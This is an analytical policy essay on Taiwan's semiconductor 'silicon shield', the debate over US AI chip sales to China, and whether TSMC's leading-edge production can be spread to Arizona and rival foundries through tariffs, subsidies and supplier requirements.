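In 2024, Lynn told senators that China could disrupt essential supplies in almost every country without an invasion or a blockade, because it "needs simply shut its own borders". The rare earth restrictions did this on a small scale. He is probably right that China could cause great harm, but he did not estimate what a complete closure would cost China, which would lose both its export income and its imports. A short or selective closure is therefore a more believable threat. It would leave TSMC's factories standing, though they might run short of Chinese materials.

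### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

In 2026 the argument about dependence turned to Nvidia's exports. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in July 2025, according to Defense One (2025). Pham and Scholten (2026) report in *The Chain of Peace* that the administration eased the rules for the more powerful H200 in January 2026 and later cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies.

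In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson defended such sales as a way to protect Taiwan. He would also let Chinese companies such as Huawei order chips from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. China would then have a reason to keep TSMC running and no easy way to replace it.

Supporters of export controls reply that selling China the chips is dangerous because it could use them for autonomous weapons, military command and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Some wanted Congress to pass the GAIN Act, which would make chipmakers offer chips to American companies before selling them to China. On this view, a lead in AI matters more than whatever restraint China's dependence on Taiwan provides.

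Another difficulty with Thompson's plan is that China may refuse to stay dependent. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), reported that Chinese regulators were considering stopping local companies from using overseas foundries, including TSMC. If they do, American permission to buy from TSMC will not preserve much dependence.

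Pham and Scholten attribute deterrence to a series of chokepoints, not to TSMC alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print leading-edge chips, and those machines need German optics and light sources. Chip designers rely on mostly American software, and foundries rely on Japanese chemicals. An invader who captured TSMC's factories would still need all of these suppliers. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the extreme ultraviolet machines remotely.

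This is a good answer to the fear that China would invade to take the factories. The fear has some basis, since Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called for seizing TSMC in 2022 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). But the chokepoints offer less protection against a blockade or a missile strike, because an attacker who wants to deny chips to others does not need working factories. Pham and Scholten think the chokepoints could also deter lesser attacks, provided governments make clear in advance what would trigger retaliation.

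They also argue that broad export controls weaken the deterrent by pushing China to replace foreign suppliers, and they prefer narrow controls with clear conditions for ending them. They admit that they are assuming the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a crisis soon could reasonably place more value on the time gained through controls.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ChinaTechNews, reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Media reports had described a relationship between him and an alleged Chinese agent, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. The Associated Press could not independently confirm those reports. Megaspeed said that it took American export law "extremely seriously".

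Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang's long effort to stay on good terms with Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China. Nvidia profits from the sales that Thompson recommends, which is a reason to treat the company's own advice with caution. The Nvidia scandal has no bearing on whether buying American-designed chips makes Beijing less likely to attack Taiwan.

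### If AI gives one side a decisive advantage

Thompson's case depends on how China would react to falling behind. He argues that if the United States alone were about to have AI that made it militarily unbeatable, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders put the harm to China from attacking TSMC at 100 units and the harm from facing an unbeatable United States at 400. If an attack were certain to prevent US dominance, it would be worthwhile once they thought that dominance was more than 25 percent likely. Chip sales to China would make US dominance less likely, because China would have comparable AI. They would also make an attack more harmful to China, because it would lose its own supply. If the harm from attacking rose to 200, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

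The weak point is the assumption that an attack would work. Pham and Scholten estimate that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent, though they note that the Federal Reserve calls the data uncertain. Destroying TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running. The United States would keep a lead of about five to one until China could make enough chips of its own. An attack would therefore help China only if the decisive advantage required many more chips than the United States already had.

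Hsiao argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for the United States than for China, which wanted unification long before modern AI. That makes Taiwan's chip factories a better target for coercion, because the United States has more to lose if production stops, but it may also make the United States more willing to defend them.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, considers this second effect a mistake, arguing that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China close to its own coast. Miller points out that the American commitment to Taiwan is older than the semiconductor and concerns far more than chips. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that Washington shared Goldstein's view, the part of the silicon shield that depends on American intervention would no longer deter them.

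### What a crisis would cost

The usual estimates run to trillions of dollars, but they measure different things. In *Deterring China*, the Iowa congressman Zach Nunn (2025) warned that a Chinese invasion could reduce world output by $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the annual total, and American markets by 34 percent. He gave no source and stated no assumptions about the length of the war, the damage to factories or the sanctions that might follow.

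Miller estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost manufacturers worldwide several trillion dollars. He assumed replacing the island's capacity would take years, partly because chipmaking machines also contain chips. His estimate covers much more than AI. Taiwan has 31 percent of the capacity for the simpler processors used in cars and household goods, and he expected smartphone production to fall by far more than half.

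A war would also cut China out of world trade, as Thompson notes in Stratechery's *Trade, Tariffs, and Tech*. Much of the total cost would therefore remain even if TSMC had moved every factory abroad.

Neither Nunn's figure nor Miller's is an estimate for a blockade, whose cost would depend on how long it lasted, whether aircraft could still carry chips out, and whether other countries imposed sanctions on China. A world total is also less useful for judging deterrence than a comparison of losses, because deterrence depends on whether Beijing thinks it could endure the crisis longer than Washington.

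### Why the absence of war settles little

The fact that China has not attacked Taiwan is weak evidence for the silicon shield. The National Institute for Public Policy counts 75 years without an invasion, and Taiwan's chip industry has been a consideration for only about the last 25. Something else prevented an invasion for the first 50 years and may still be doing so.

Even the last 25 years of peace are weak evidence, because war would have been unlikely in any single year under either theory. Suppose the annual risk of war is 1 percent if dependence deters China and 3 percent if it tempts China. The chance of 25 peaceful years is then 78 percent under deterrence and 47 percent under temptation. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now consider the deterrence theory about 62 percent likely.

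Near misses do not settle the matter either. Friedman counted the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan as a success for supply chains. An Open Markets Institute paper on industrial shocks counts two near wars between the same countries as narrowly avoided disasters.

Chinese leaders' internal plans would be better evidence. They would support deterrence if they showed leaders delaying action to avoid losing TSMC's chips, and temptation if they showed leaders timing pressure on Taiwan to coincide with American chip shortages. Lynn's prediction of coercion would come true without a war if Washington gave up a position on Taiwan because it feared losing chips.

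The possible Chinese ban on overseas foundries could partly test the silicon shield theory. The ban would reduce what China stands to lose from an attack, so if the theory is right, pressure on Taiwan should increase afterwards. But the result would be hard to interpret if China's military strength grew over the same period.

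## Can AI chip production be spread out?

Whether AI chip production can be spread out depends partly on why chipmaking became concentrated in Taiwan. Lynn wrote in 2012 that political decisions caused the concentration of industry, and that neither technology nor market forces made it inevitable. If he is right, governments can reverse it by changing the rules. But if TSMC outcompeted other chipmakers because it is unusually good at a very expensive business, new rules might move some of its factories without producing a rival.

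### How TSMC became dominant

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government, the Dutch company Philips and private investors. It manufactured only other companies' designs, so customers did not have to hand their plans to a competitor. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that TSMC's attention to customers made the fabless industry possible, in which companies design chips but don't manufacture them. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from building and equipping factories, so the foundry with the most customers can spread those costs over the most chips and afford the next generation of machines. Switching foundries is also hard, because getting a chip to work on another foundry's process takes years.

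Lynn's account explains some of this. Taiwan's government helped to pay for TSMC, and American trade policy did not stop production from concentrating in Taiwan. But Taiwan also backed UMC, by Lynn's own account, and both companies sold under the same trade rules. UMC had only 4.35 percent of the world foundry market in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC had 70.4 percent in the last quarter of that year. State support may explain why the foundries are in Taiwan, but TSMC's lead over UMC probably has more to do with how it ran its business.

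Julien (2022) reported in *The Corner Newsletter*, an Open Markets publication, that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 37 to 12 percent in three decades. By June 2023, outside manufacturers made 20 to 25 percent of the silicon in Intel's chips. Julien blamed the fall in US share on loose antitrust enforcement and pressure from shareholders, which led companies to spend money on acquisitions and share buybacks instead of factories. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, blamed a fundamental change in the economics of leading-edge manufacturing, an explanation also given in the journal *American Affairs*. Both explanations could be true, since a company that spends too little on its factories suffers more when each new one costs more.

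### The lesson of the 1980s

Lynn's best evidence that law can spread out an industry is the dispute over Japanese memory chips. IBM had opened its personal computer to outside suppliers in 1981, and Japanese companies such as NEC and Fujitsu took over much of the supply with their government's support. *America's BREAK and TAKE Economic System* (Lynn, 2022) says that Washington imposed quotas and tariffs and pressed American importers to buy from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Europe. Phenomenal World (2023) describes the aim as American dominance rather than a wider spread of production, but some production did move to other countries. American policy was not the only cause, because South Korean companies were already investing heavily in memory.

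The industry then became concentrated again elsewhere. By 2012, by Lynn's figures, South Korea had about 60 percent of the world's DRAM capacity, most of it around Seoul. Lynn would argue that this happened because Washington stopped enforcing limits in the 1990s. Even so, the pattern suggests that the economics of chipmaking favour a few large producers, and that any limit would have to be permanent.

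DRAM was also an easier case than AI processors. Memory chips are a standard product, so a computer maker could replace a Japanese chip with a Korean one, and American companies had led the market only a few years earlier. An AI processor is designed around one foundry's process. No other foundry has made leading AI processors on anything like TSMC's scale, and although quotas can shift orders to a capable rival, they cannot quickly create one.

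### What the 25 percent rule would require

In *Antimonopoly Power*, Lynn (2021) revived the 25 percent import cap he had proposed in 2005 and applied it to TSMC. He wanted the US government to raise tariffs on Taiwan over the following six months and to impose growing fines on companies that imported TSMC's chips.

If Taiwan makes 90 percent of leading-edge chips and world output stays the same, cutting its share to 25 percent means production elsewhere must grow 7.5-fold, from 10 to 75 percent of the total. The task looks easier under a broader definition of advanced chips. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) counts 16- and 14-nanometre processes and all newer ones, which have smaller numbers, and puts Taiwan's share of that capacity at 66 percent. I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by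 2030* gives a forecast of 58 percent for the same broad category. Semiconductor Digest puts Taiwan's 2023 share of a narrower group of processes at nearly 80 percent.

| Measure | Taiwan's share | Increase needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips, common estimate | 90% | 7.5 times |
| Narrower group of advanced processes, 2023 (Semiconductor Digest) | about 80% | 3.8 times |
| 16/14 nanometres and newer, 2024 (TrendForce) | 66% | 2.2 times |
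| 16/14 nanometres and newer, 2030 forecast (I-Connect007) | 58% | 1.8 times |

The top row is the best guide to AI chips, because the broad category includes many older and simpler products. All four calculations assume that Taiwan's output shrinks as production grows elsewhere. If Taiwan kept making as many leading-edge chips as it does now, other countries would need to increase production 27-fold before Taiwan's share fell to a quarter.

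TSMC's expansion in Arizona gives a rough idea of the cost. In July 2026, the company announced four more fabs there for $100 billion, or $25 billion each. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says that the completed site will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. If TSMC makes 90 percent of the world's supply, Arizona would make 27 percent. Eight of the ten planned fabs should use these processes, and at $25 billion each they would cost about $200 billion. At that rate, shifting the 65 percent of world output in the first calculation would cost about $480 billion, or nearly nine years of TSMC's investment at its 2026 level. Much of that spending would happen anyway as demand grows, so the rule's cost would be the extra expense of building outside Taiwan, plus any Taiwanese capacity left idle.

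Lynn's timetable was much too short. He wrote that a new factory can take "a year or more", but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes two to three. TSMC's Arizona project has taken longer than that. The company announced it in 2020 and started volume production in late 2024. In 2022, TSMC expected its second Arizona fab to open in 2026. It later postponed the opening to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The tariffs and fines Lynn proposed would have raised costs for years before buyers had another source.

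### Arizona at the end of 2026

Only one of TSMC's planned Arizona fabs is making chips. It uses a 4-nanometre process, and the City of Phoenix reports that its yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to yields in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fab is contributing to profits. It is supplying Apple alone with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Nvidia has also had Blackwell wafers made there since 2025.

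The second fab was due to receive its equipment in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 but announced no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Reports from the ceremony differ on the size of the investment. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, wrote that Wei had added $100 billion, which could bring the total to $365 billion. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that the company confirmed only the existing $265 billion.

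TSMC still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government wants to keep it that way. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described a rule called N-2, under which TSMC's foreign fabs could use only processes at least two generations behind its newest. The 4-nanometre process used in Arizona is two generations behind the 2-nanometre process. Under a strict version of the rule, Arizona could still make large numbers of useful AI chips, but the most advanced ones would always be made in Taiwan first.

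Packaging is the more immediate weakness. AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one working unit. Early in 2026, Thompson noted that TSMC had to send its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging and testing. If that remained the only route, losing Taiwan would stop the supply of finished chips, no matter how many wafers Arizona made.

TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported that two such plants should open by 2028. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where one of the world's largest packaging bases is under construction in Chiayi county, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*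 (2026). Using outside contractors would do little to spread production out, because companies based in Taiwan and China have more than 70 percent of the market for outsourced packaging and testing, according to Zeng (2026) of the research company IDC.

TSMC's Arizona expansion also differs somewhat from what Lynn recommended. In 2021 he warned that simply bringing production home could make Americans less safe by concentrating capacity again. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Phoenix is far from Taiwan's earthquakes and the Chinese military, but a long power or water outage there could affect all of these facilities at once.

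### A second factory is not a second supplier

TSMC's factories in Taiwan and Arizona share management, process research and many suppliers. An earthquake in Hsinchu would not damage a factory in Phoenix, but a financial crisis at TSMC, a computer virus in its systems or a flaw in a new process could affect both. TSMC would also still set prices and decide which customers get chips first.

Lynn's 25 percent rule could leave this dependence almost untouched. If TSMC's Arizona plants made 27 percent of the world's leading-edge chips and American buyers needed 60 percent, the rule would let those buyers get a quarter of their supply, or 15 percent of world output, from Taiwan. They could buy Arizona's 27 percent and get the remaining 18 percent from other companies. This would satisfy the rule, but TSMC would still supply 70 percent of American demand. Lynn also wanted to punish companies that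 fail to diversify their suppliers, and reducing TSMC's dominance would depend mostly on that second requirement.

Intel and Samsung are the obvious alternatives to TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it did not expect TSMC's first until the third. This does not prove that Intel and Samsung were ahead, because each company names its own processes. The products, Intel's own Panther Lake computer processor and Samsung's own Exynos phone chip, show that both companies can manufacture advanced chips, but not that either can make Nvidia's largest processors in volume at a competitive cost.

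Intel and Samsung's main problem is finding customers. Thompson points out that an AI company would have to spend years adapting a design to either foundry, and would risk delays and faulty products. Without large outside orders, a second foundry cannot easily pay for the factories or gain the experience that would make it a safer choice. It may make sense for each customer to stay with TSMC, even if all of them would be better off if TSMC had a strong rival.

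### What each policy can reach

Subsidies can help with both location and competition, depending on who receives them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing and $13 billion for research, according to The American Prospect (2025). At $25 billion per fab, the manufacturing money would pay for fewer than two, so it works only by inducing companies to invest their own money. A grant to TSMC moves production out of Taiwan but also strengthens the dominant foundry, while a grant to Intel supports a rival if Intel can find customers.

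Open Markets supported public investment but objected to the terms. In May 2022, Julien complained that Congress was about to give chipmakers $52 billion with too little control over how they spent it. He cited Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government receive shares in the companies it helped, and a call for a ten-year halt to share buybacks. The final law barred companies from spending the grants on buybacks, though they could still buy back shares with other money. The government later took a stake in Intel, which was closer to what Sanders had wanted.

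By 2024, Lynn was calling the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, two of Congress's "most important antimonopoly actions" in history. That label makes sense if antimonopoly policy means reducing dependence on any one country, but it is harder to apply to the foundry market, where TSMC remains dominant and has itself received public money.

Tariffs mainly affect where chips are made. The US-Taiwan trade agreement of January 2026 uses them to encourage construction in America. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the deal provides $250 billion in direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain. Under the January terms, a Taiwanese company could import 2.5 times the planned capacity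 of its U.S. fabs without paying special chip tariffs while building them. After completion, the allowance would fall to 1.5 times the new capacity.

A company that used the whole of the later allowance would supply 60 percent of its American sales from Taiwan, well above Lynn's limit of 25 percent, which would allow one chip from Taiwan for every three made elsewhere. A more ambitious goal, mentioned on the industry forum SemiWiki, is to move as much as 40 percent of Taiwan's chip capacity to the United States. If Taiwan started with 90 percent of leading-edge production, it would still have 54 percent. TSMC can satisfy either policy by building more of its own fabs, so neither requires its customers to find another supplier.

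Tariffs on chips can also easily miss those that arrive inside finished servers. Lynn recognised this problem in 2021 and wanted customs officials to trace components through the supply chain, as they already do to enforce trade agreements.

Using antitrust law to split TSMC into two companies would give customers a choice of supplier, but one blockade could still stop both if they kept their factories in Taiwan. American authorities would also struggle to order such a split without Taiwan's cooperation. Blocking mergers would do little to reduce TSMC's dominance, because the company grew mainly by building factories.

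Requiring companies to buy from more than one supplier is the only one of Lynn's tools that addresses both problems directly, as long as the second supplier is independent and has its factories elsewhere. If the large AI chip designers had to place 20 percent of their orders with a second foundry, Intel or Samsung would get the steady demand that both lack. Designers would have to adapt some products to two processes and might get worse chips from the second foundry. Phasing in the requirement would be more realistic than Lynn's six-month schedule. The requirement would also have to cover packaging, or both suppliers might send their chips to the same plants in Taiwan.

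### Does resilience pay for itself?

Lynn expected stronger competition to pay for the change. He also argued in 2021 that any cost to consumers would probably be small and temporary, because manufacturing is a small part of the price of most products. This is plausible for Nvidia, which could still keep most of a Blackwell chip's price even if a second foundry doubled the production cost.

Unused factory capacity is a bigger expense. A $25 billion fab, spread over five years, costs $5 billion a year whether or not it has enough orders. If two half-empty fabs do the work of one, their owners pay an extra $5 billion a year for the same number of chips. Competition might offset some of that through lower prices or better technology, but Lynn has not shown that it would offset all of it. His fallback argument, that greater security would justify a permanent cost, is easier to defend.

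The extra capacity costs much less when demand exceeds supply, because both factories can be full. Demand exceeded supply in early 2026, when Wei said AI companies had told him that TSMC's chips were their main bottleneck. Thompson attributes the shortage to TSMC's earlier caution. The company's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT's release set off a surge in data centre spending. TSMC raised its investment by 37 percent to $41 billion in 2025 and planned $52 billion to $56 billion for 2026, but Wei expected little of the new capacity to be ready before 2028.

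Lynn and Julien had already argued in 2022 that dominant companies restrict investment and so cause shortages. Thompson's more benign explanation is that TSMC bears the loss if it builds too much, while its customers bear much of the loss if it builds too little. For example, a hypothetical $25 billion fab might earn TSMC $40 billion after running costs if demand appears, and nothing otherwise. TSMC should build it only if it thinks the chance of that demand is above 62.5 percent. If customers would gain another $60 billion from meeting that demand, the fab would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole at any chance above 25 percent.

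A rival foundry would narrow this gap. If failing to meet the demand would also cost TSMC $10 billion in existing business, it would build whenever the chance of that demand appearing was above 50 percent. This supports Lynn's claim that competition can increase capacity, even if TSMC never held back supply on purpose. Shortages could still happen, since rivals can also misjudge demand.

Customers could instead take on some of the risk by paying TSMC in advance or guaranteeing their orders. That might bring new factories sooner than waiting for Intel or Samsung to catch up, but it would commit more of the customers' money to TSMC and leave less for a second supplier.
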